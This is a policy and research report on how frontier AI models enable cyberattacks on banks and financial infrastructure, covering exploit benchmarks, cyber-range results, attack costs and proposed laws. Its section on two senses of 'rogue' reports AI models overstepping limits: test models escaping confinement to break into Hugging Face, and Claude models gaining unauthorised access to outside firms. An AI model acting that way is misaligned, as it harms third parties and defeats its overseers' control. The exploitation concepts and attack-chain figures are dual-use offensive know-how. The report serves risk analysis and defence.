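# AI-enabled attacks on computer systems and financial infrastructure as the reason for frontier AI cybersecurity duties

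## The threat model and the terms it uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have imposed or proposed duties on the companies that build them, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and reporting serious incidents. A recurring argument for these duties is that such a model could help someone break into computer systems, or could break in without anyone asking it to, harming banks, payments and markets. A threat model is an account of this kind, which states who could cause harm, by what steps, to what target and with what result.

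Financial authorities take the danger seriously. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to a meeting about AI-powered attacks on bank systems (Axios, *AI's threat to your money*, 2026). At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He put the effect on cyber risk first among the risks that frontier models raise, and asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

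Their fears combine into roughly this scenario. Several dozen banks send payments through software run by a company that few of their customers have heard of. Attackers use an AI model to search that software. The model finds a flaw that the company does not know about, and the attackers use it to break in. When the company's staff notice, they cannot tell which machines to trust, so they shut everything down. The banks can no longer send payments in the usual way, which holds up wages and house purchases. Other banks that were counting on incoming money to make their own payments start to run short, and people whose banks have no connection with the company begin to worry about their deposits.

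Much of this already happened once, before today's AI models existed. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, used confidential transaction records to study a multiday cyberattack on a technology supplier shared by a number of US banks. The supplier took its systems offline. Compared with other banks, its customers sent 33 per cent fewer payments on the first day over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Some banks awaiting that money had to borrow or draw down reserves. Yet the attack disrupted only 0.32 per cent of all Fedwire payments that day. The largest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly, the affected banks switched to slower manual methods, and the Federal Reserve kept the system open into the evening. Anyone who argues that AI would turn such an event into a national emergency has to explain what would be different,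 such as a bigger supplier, a longer outage or an attack on several suppliers at once.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker could use. Once the software's maker knows of the flaw, it can publish a correction, called a patch, which protects the users who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to breach a system. Not every flaw that a model finds gives an attacker a useful way in, since an attacker may be unable to reach some flaws and may gain little from others.

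An attack chain is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to stealing data or causing disruption. In between, the attacker studies the target, gets in, gains wider permissions and moves from machine to machine. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue that this structure suits AI unusually well because each step returns logs, error messages or code that a model can read and that show at once whether the step worked. They say the turning point comes when a model can link the steps reliably with little human oversight, which is much harder than finding one exploit.

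"Frontier model" is the least consistently defined of these terms. California, New York and Illinois define it by the computing used in training, which must exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole, uses the term for advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests. A capable model trained with less computing could fall outside the first definition but inside the other two.

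Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model and determine its answers. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's safeguards and where the developer cannot monitor its use. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. The developer cannot switch off a copy that has been published or stolen.

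Financial market infrastructure means the shared systems that process payments and clear and settle trades. The Bank of England supervises three broad kinds. A central counterparty, or clearing house, steps between the two sides of a trade, so that each deals with the clearing house instead of the other. After the trade, a central securities depository makes sure that the shares or bonds and the money for them change hands. A payment system operator lets businesses and individuals transfer funds. The supplier in the scenario above is a technology company that sells to banks, and is none of these. The difference affects how bad an attack could get. Banks found slower ways to work without the supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied, but the European Systemic Risk Board warns that market infrastructures are harder to replace.

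### Five links from a model to severe harm

For an AI-enabled attack to end as the authorities fear, five things have to happen:

1. A capable model exists, one that can do a substantial part of an attacker's work.
2. Someone or something uses it: a person turns it on a target, or it acts without permission.
3. The intrusion succeeds, which means that the attack chain runs far enough to give control of a real, defended system.
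4. The trouble spreads from the first victim to other firms, through shared suppliers, common software or missed payments.
5. The harm is severe, because the disruption reaches widely enough or lasts long enough that ordinary back-up arrangements cannot absorb it.

Each link depends on those before it, so the chance of the whole chain is the product of the chance that a capable model exists, the chance that someone uses it if it does, and so on down to severe harm. Halving any one factor halves the result if the others stay the same. But the product describes a single attempt, and AI's largest effect may be to increase the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of causing severe harm. A hundred independent attempts then carry about a 10 per cent chance of causing it at least once, and a thousand carry about a 63 per cent chance. The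 European Systemic Risk Board similarly argues that financial stability relies on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping", and that cheap automation threatens both conditions.

Attackers do not always need a frontier model. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that attackers had used less sophisticated models to find vulnerabilities by wrapping them in purpose-built software (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). This weakens the case for duties that bind only the developers of the largest models, but does not defeat it, because weaker models can acquire the abilities of stronger ones. Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body that six large AI companies belong to, told the same hearing that a rival can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards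 (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

How the chain ends depends largely on who uses the model. The European Systemic Risk Board describes three hypothetical cases, without assigning them probabilities. In the first, organised criminals steal money from small banks, other lenders and crypto firms. Some of the crypto firms go bankrupt, but the wider financial system keeps working. In the second, foreign intelligence services gain hidden access to large banks and central banks. Because they want secrets, they have good reason to keep the systems running. Only the third case leads to severe disruption of core services. In it, a hostile state seeks that disruption, attacks market infrastructure directly, and supports the attack by spreading disinformation and deliberately leaking the AI model to others. Evidence that criminals are making money with AI is therefore weak evidence for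 the catastrophic version of the threat, which requires either an attacker with a different motive or an accident.

How far an attack spreads depends on how much the victims have in common. A June 2026 letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), attributes 30 per cent of data breaches across all industries in 2025 to outside vendors, and quotes an analysis that concluded nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and security services. For severity, the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, an entry in the British government's register of national risks, describes a reasonable worst case in which a sophisticated attack puts one financial market infrastructure firm out of action for at least a week, with partial outages for a few weeks after that.

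A duty can act on any link. A developer can address the first by testing a model before release, and the second by checking who its customers are and guarding its weights. Banks and their suppliers can patch faster to stop intrusions, keep a second way of sending payments so that trouble does not spread, and practise recovery so that it does not last. In practice, AI laws fall mainly on developers and so on the first two links, while financial supervisors work on the other three. In 2026, for instance, the Bank of England is using its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* to rehearse the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper on the responses of financial authorities, finds that they are mostly tightening existing cyber rules instead of writing new ones for AI. In his letter, Bailey asks for both responsible release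 of models and recovery plans at banks.

### Two senses of "rogue"

Policymakers use the word "rogue" for two dangers. One is misuse, in which people (a "rogue actor" or "rogue state") deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. The other is unauthorised AI action, in which an AI system takes harmful steps that no person asked for or approved.

The second sense became more common in Washington after July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about this and other cases of "AI models going rogue", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representative Ted Lieu, promoting a bill in response, warned that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", according to a report on his office's website.

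A law that covers one sense may miss the other. The June 2026 order addresses misuse when it tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". But nobody directed OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, so a crime defined by what a person knowingly did fits that event badly. According to an opinion article on Lieu's site, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a human who had done the same would have committed a felony.

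Conversely, rules written for AI that acts without permission can miss criminals who use AI. Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models. A company could use that ability to halt a model acting without permission on its own servers, or to cut off a criminal who rents access to the model there, but not to stop a criminal who runs downloaded or stolen weights. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios described in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would have a federal standards agency write guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks autonomously. The guidance would cover checks on what agents do and tamper-proof logs of their actions. It might help a bank catch its own misbehaving agent, but an attacker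 has no reason to follow it.

The 2023 US order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in the Federal Register, covered both dangers. Its definition of the models of concern listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" alongside the evasion of human control. Some events, though, fit neither description. Lieu's site also reports that Anthropic, reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, found three incidents since April 2026 in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies. An outside vendor had given the models internet access by mistake, so they had not escaped from confinement, and nobody had approved the attacks. A rule that covers only malicious people, or only models that break out of confinement, would miss all three incidents.

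### Timeline

The first of these duties came from the 2023 order, which named automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as a risk more than two years before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that made the danger vivid. Meserole argues that the model's abilities should not have surprised anyone, because they continued a trend visible for nearly two years.

- On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the 2023 order, which had the Commerce Department collect test results and security plans from developers of the largest models, and which the next administration revoked on its first day in office, as Mondaq recounts.
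- On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which the New York Law Journal (2025) describes as similar in its legal framing to the New York law that followed.
- On 7 April 2026, the date that Aldasoro and colleagues give, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and released it only to selected partners.
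- On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the order that set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.
- In October 2026 reports of AI agents hitting US banks, which Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, relayed from Axios, coincided with a growing wave of cyberattacks in Japan.

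## Finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks

A model's ability to serve as the first link in the threat model depends largely on how well it can find vulnerabilities and build exploits, two tasks that are easy to confuse. Finding a vulnerability means showing that a program misbehaves, often with an input that crashes it. Building an exploit means steering that misbehaviour until the program does what the attacker wants. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) explains that an input that triggers a bug proves only that the bug is reachable, not that anyone could do harm with it.

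A software flaw might let a program write a few bytes past the end of the memory it set aside. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program. To get further, the attacker has to work out what lies next in memory, arrange for something useful to be there, and use the stray write to read or change other parts of memory. Security researchers call each such ability a primitive. With enough primitives, the attacker can make the machine run commands that its owner never allowed, which is called arbitrary code execution. One standard defence shuffles the layout of memory so that the attacker cannot predict where anything is. Another, a sandbox, confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over does not also control the rest of the machine.

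*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned a crash into an exploit. The model started with five lines of code that crashed a debugging version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but only produced an error message in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 identified the underlying bug, used it to read memory that should have been inaccessible, and went on to run a protected program. The exploit stopped working when the researchers switched the standard defences back on.

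AI models became much better at building exploits in 2026. Every model that Cheng and colleagues describe could trigger the known V8 bugs it was given, but only those from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards exploiting them. The strongest models of February could barely build exploits even with most defences turned off.

### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes it as better at finding vulnerabilities. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, had already outperformed Claude Opus 5 by a wide margin on most cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The most detailed figures for that autumn's models are for OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

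GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected defenders on 5 November, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. It built working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built exploits for 166 with the same surrounding software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that at least ten of the exploitation techniques were previously unknown. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, including a proposed patch for each of the 948 flaws. Kovacs (2026) estimates the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

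Even here, 45 per cent of the reproduced flaws yielded no working exploit. All 948 exploits let someone who already has ordinary user access to a machine become its administrator. That helps an attacker partway through an attack, but does not give them initial access.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents but got no hints and had to find the flaws itself. It compromised the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It compromised the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found bugs and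 exploit primitives in Chromium and Firefox but had never produced a complete exploit.

The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the flaws had been planted. Astra found one in a widely deployed database system that lets anyone with network access to the server run commands on it, which matters more to a bank than any of the Linux exploits. However, Astra broke none of Irregular's fully hardened targets. OpenAI also calls its own browser and kernel targets hardened, so either the two firms use the word differently, or the long runs with dozens of helpers made the difference. If the long runs made the difference, an attacker's budget matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

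### ExploitGym

To compare models on exploitation alone, Wang and colleagues collected 898 vulnerabilities from real software: 520 from 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. They gave each model the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and two hours to work. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a secret string that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. A second AI agent then checked that the model had used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

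The researchers ran the main trials with the standard defences off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Exploits with defences off | Of these, still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17 per cent of the flaws with the defences off and 5 per cent with them on. The first figure overstates what an attacker could expect, because real targets have defences and attackers have to find the flaw themselves. In other ways, both figures are too low. Each model had one attempt, and in a longer trial Mythos Preview was still adding successes after six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped improving within 30 minutes. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview also captured the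 secret string in 69 further tasks through a flaw that the researchers had not pointed out.

Later models score much higher. Bot Mutiny gives 48.5 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4 per cent for Astra. These scores aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 17 per cent, because OpenAI uses a revised set of 869 tasks and limits how much text a model generates instead of how long it runs. The set-up matters a lot: GPT-5.5 exploited 13 per cent of the flaws in the original trial, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 26 per cent in OpenAI's. The same article gives GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5 per cent, more than its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, later scored. The test most likely became harder, since the revised version keeps models offline and stops them from installing extra software.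 The rise from 32.1 to 48.5 per cent between two successive models is therefore better evidence of progress than any comparison with the spring scores.

Models can also score higher by remembering published flaws. On ExploitBench, a separate test built on 41 known V8 flaws, Astra scored 100 per cent. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different, already public one that it recalled. OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze. During the rebuilt test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

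### Flaws in software that people use

Anthropic counts more than 10,000 serious flaws found with Mythos Preview. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system promoted mainly for its security, for 27 years. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found roughly 2,000 bugs. The Mythos models helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some of them 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. Fadilpašić's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (2026) reports that US government tests found vulnerabilities in the government's own secret systems.

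The old flaws are the most significant of these because experts had examined OpenBSD and Firefox for decades, so a flaw that lasted 20 years had survived many human searches. Many operators of old systems treat the age of software as a sign of its safety, and they now have less reason to do so.

One discovery was in mathematics rather than code. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so losing half the bits makes an attack far more than twice as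 fast. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no systems were exposed. If a similar attack were found on a signature scheme in daily use, every system relying on the scheme would have to replace it.

### Did the warnings serve as marketing?

Anthropic sells the models it warns about, and calling a product too dangerous for general release is also a way to advertise it. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a developer's post on the blog I've done some things, suggests that the motive may instead have been that Mythos cost too much to offer to everyone. To check whether claims about its bug-finding were hype, the developer built a test from nine flaws Mythos had found. Several other models could identify each flaw when pointed directly at it, which means that much of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

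Outside tests bear on whether Anthropic exaggerated, though they cannot reveal its motives. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench, which uses software to score every step, with no human or AI judge. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one did so twice with proprietary software around it. One of Mythos Preview's exploits followed a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

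Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the verdicts that Mythos Preview was "overhyped" to people who had seen an earlier version of the model. It suggests that other such verdicts relied on tests so easy that the top models all scored near the maximum. Epoch's own index, which includes harder tests, shows a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, reached three quarters of Mythos Preview's total on ExploitGym, which also shows that the skill was real and not unique to Anthropic. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. OpenAI put Astra on general release, with safeguards, less than four months later, so Anthropic's warning was too mild, at least on timing.

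The charge is stronger against the headline counts. "More than 10,000 serious flaws" is good advertising, but readers can't tell from the number alone how many of those flaws an attacker could have used.

### The patching race

Fixing a flaw before attackers exploit it takes several steps. The finder reports it to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, write a patch and publish it. Every user then has to install the patch. AI has sped up the early steps more than the later ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many open-source maintainers must sort through more reports in the same limited time.

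Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet updated. ExploitBench closely imitates this situation by giving the model the vulnerable program and the patch and asking for an exploit. Astra's perfect score there, even after discounting for what it may have memorized, suggests that a bank that takes weeks to install a patch is relying on its attackers to be slow. Some attackers need not wait for the patch. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the Linux flaws.

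Defenders appear to be working harder and still falling behind, based on the available statistics. The number of critical flaws published each day has risen from about 7 to 10 and then to almost 20. Fixes to Firefox have increased sixfold, but the share of known critical flaws that are fully fixed has dropped from 38 to 26 per cent.

Defenders can fix more flaws even as the share they fix falls. Suppose they had fixed 38 of 100 known critical flaws, and the number of known flaws then doubled. A share of 26 per cent would mean 52 fixes, 14 more than before. But the number of open flaws, which are the ones that matter to attackers, would have risen from 62 to 148.

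The daily count is a weak measure of what AI has done to security. It rises when more people search for flaws, companies write more software, reporting rules change or maintainers clear a backlog, and AI may have little to do with some of these. It can also rise when security improves. Firefox fixes rose sixfold, but most of the danger was probably there already, and users are safer now that Mozilla has removed it. The count omits flaws that criminals find and keep secret. It also does not separate flaws that lead to a working attack from those that do not, although nearly half of the Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced did not lead to one, at least in that run. Better measures would be the time from a patch's publication to the first attack that uses the flaw, and the number of organisations still exposed at that point.

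### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

People who argue that AI favours attackers usually reason that a defender must cover every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable flaws and its owner fixes 95. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 83 per cent. Fixing 99 reduces that to 30 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, which are usually the hardest to make.

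That calculation assumes that the attacker's search is independent of the defender's. If both use the same model, the attacker is likely to miss the same flaws the defender missed. Different models are less likely to miss the same flaws. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 had 120 successes, 29 of which Mythos Preview did not achieve. A defender who used only Mythos Preview, and fixed everything it could exploit, would still have been vulnerable to about a quarter of GPT-5.5's attacks. Running several models over the same code therefore helps more than running one model more often, though repeated runs also help.

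Defenders have a large advantage because they can go first. A company can scan its code before releasing it, and the selected defenders who get early access to the strongest models can use them before most attackers do. OpenAI's Linux run shows how cheap this has become. Its $1.2 million cost is small for the companies that depend on Linux, whereas an attacker who wanted a single exploit would have gained little from the other 947.

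Keeping source code secret gives software makers less of a head start over attackers than it used to, and a bank's supplier can no longer count on secrecy to protect the software it sells. Attackers who had only the compiled program once had to spend weeks working out what it did, while its maker could read the source. OpenAI tested Astra's reverse engineering on 262 files compiled from 19 privately written programs, which Astra could not have seen in training. Given four attempts at each file, Astra fully solved 99.2 per cent, against 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

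An attacker may also need more than one flaw. Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular's testers had first switched off the browser's sandbox, and they note that a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Each extra layer of defence multiplies the attacker's work in this way. In Wang and colleagues' trials, standard layers of defence that were all in use before Mythos Preview existed stopped 71 per cent of the model's exploits.

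Whether attackers or defenders gain more from these models depends on how quickly the defender can act. Browser makers can send users a fix within days, so they probably gain more than their attackers do. OpenAI warns in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders have limited time to prepare before such abilities spread. That may be enough time for browser makers, but it is much less likely to be enough for a bank that runs decades-old software, cannot restart its payment systems at will, and depends on a supplier to write the patch.

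## Carrying an attack through a whole network

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or machine, which is only part of an attack chain. A model that does each step well may still fail to complete the chain, because errors accumulate.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95 per cent of the time. If a single failure ended the attack, the model would complete it in 19 per cent of attempts. If the model could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the success rate would rise to 92 per cent. Noticing a mistake and recovering from it can therefore matter as much as skill at any one step.

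In Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 per cent of the time on isolated network-attack tasks, but only 27 per cent of the time on scenarios with many stages, where it had to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the isolated tasks and 59 per cent on the scenarios. The two models would look almost equally dangerous if they were judged only on the isolated tasks.

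Researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. They give the model a goal and let it attack without human help. They can then count the steps it completes and repeat the attack from the same starting point.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range. The range simulates a company network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges had, and unlike them it has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

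AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

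Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out three important limits of the result: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, but the result therefore does not show what a customer could do with the public version.

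The setup error is harder to allow for, because it was present in every run and repeating the test does not correct it. Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network as it was set up. If its true success rate there were 78 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a streak. But the twelve runs do not show how the model would do on other networks.

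Even so, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The earlier ranges

AISI's earlier tests show how quickly models reached this point. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack in an industrial setting. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could break in.

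| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The figures in the table come from a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. Anthropic had improved the model's results without giving it a new name, so a rule that requires testing only at a model's first release could miss a gain of this size.

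AISI also has a suite of 96 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, web exploitation or cryptography. The tasks have four difficulty levels. The easiest level suits someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. The next two suit people with one to three and three to ten years of security experience, and the hardest usually requires more than ten. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes 22 seconds that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

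GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos Preview on the hardest narrow tasks, 71.4 to 68.6 per cent, but completed The Last Ones half as often. The newer version of Mythos Preview may explain part of the gap in completions. Still, a regulator who ranked the two models by their narrow-task scores would have put them in the wrong order for attacks on a whole network, which matter more to a bank.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

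AISI measures progress on the narrow tasks by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long an expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The new rate multiplies the horizon by almost 6 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the old rate. The new estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

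Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon would take nearly two years to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours, but Mythos Preview appeared less than a year after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks, so this comparison exaggerates the jump, but not by enough to explain it.

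The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so AISI can no longer tell how far the best models' abilities extend. This is despite AISI making the test artificially hard by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes models working under a low token limit, which an attacker has no reason to adopt.

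Zero Energy is the best update available, but it does not yield a new doubling time. Success on a long chain can go from rare to routine with a modest change in skill. In a 32-step attack without retries, a model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time finishes 3 per cent of attempts, while one that completes each step 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 97 per cent. A change from certain failure with GPT-5.6 Sol to near-certain success with GPT-6 Astra may therefore reflect only a somewhat higher success rate at each step. A defender who watches only completed attacks would get little warning of such a change. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI also does, gives more warning.

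### What an attack costs

The expected cost of a successful attack is the cost of each attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt with an expensive model costs $5,000 to $10,000 and 6 in 10 succeed, the rate Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones, the expected cost of a success is about $8,300 to $16,700.

The much lower figures for cheaper models, about $50 to $100, are prices per attempt rather than per successful attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length attempt on a range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. On average GLM-5.2 got only as far as step 11 of The Last Ones, so $46 typically paid for about a third of an attack. If attempts cost $100 each and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost $1,000 on average,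 and a low price doesn't help an attacker whose model cannot complete the attack at all.

Cheaper models do save money on easier work. When AISI compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker could use the cheap model for routine steps and pay for a better one only where the cheap one gets stuck.

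GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy, so its median cost of $168 per attempt is also its median cost per success. An expert would charge much more even for the easier range, where 20 hours of work at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. If someone removed the model's safeguards, an attacker could try a thousand companies for about $168,000. The lower price therefore matters mainly because it allows more attempts, as in the threat model's arithmetic, and less because it saves money on each one.

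These prices cover only the use of the model. The attacker may also have to pay for a way into the network, and must then turn control of the network into money or disruption. Dividing by the success rate also assumes that failures don't reduce the attacker's later chances. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the victim, who can then block the attacker's way in.

### What the ranges leave out

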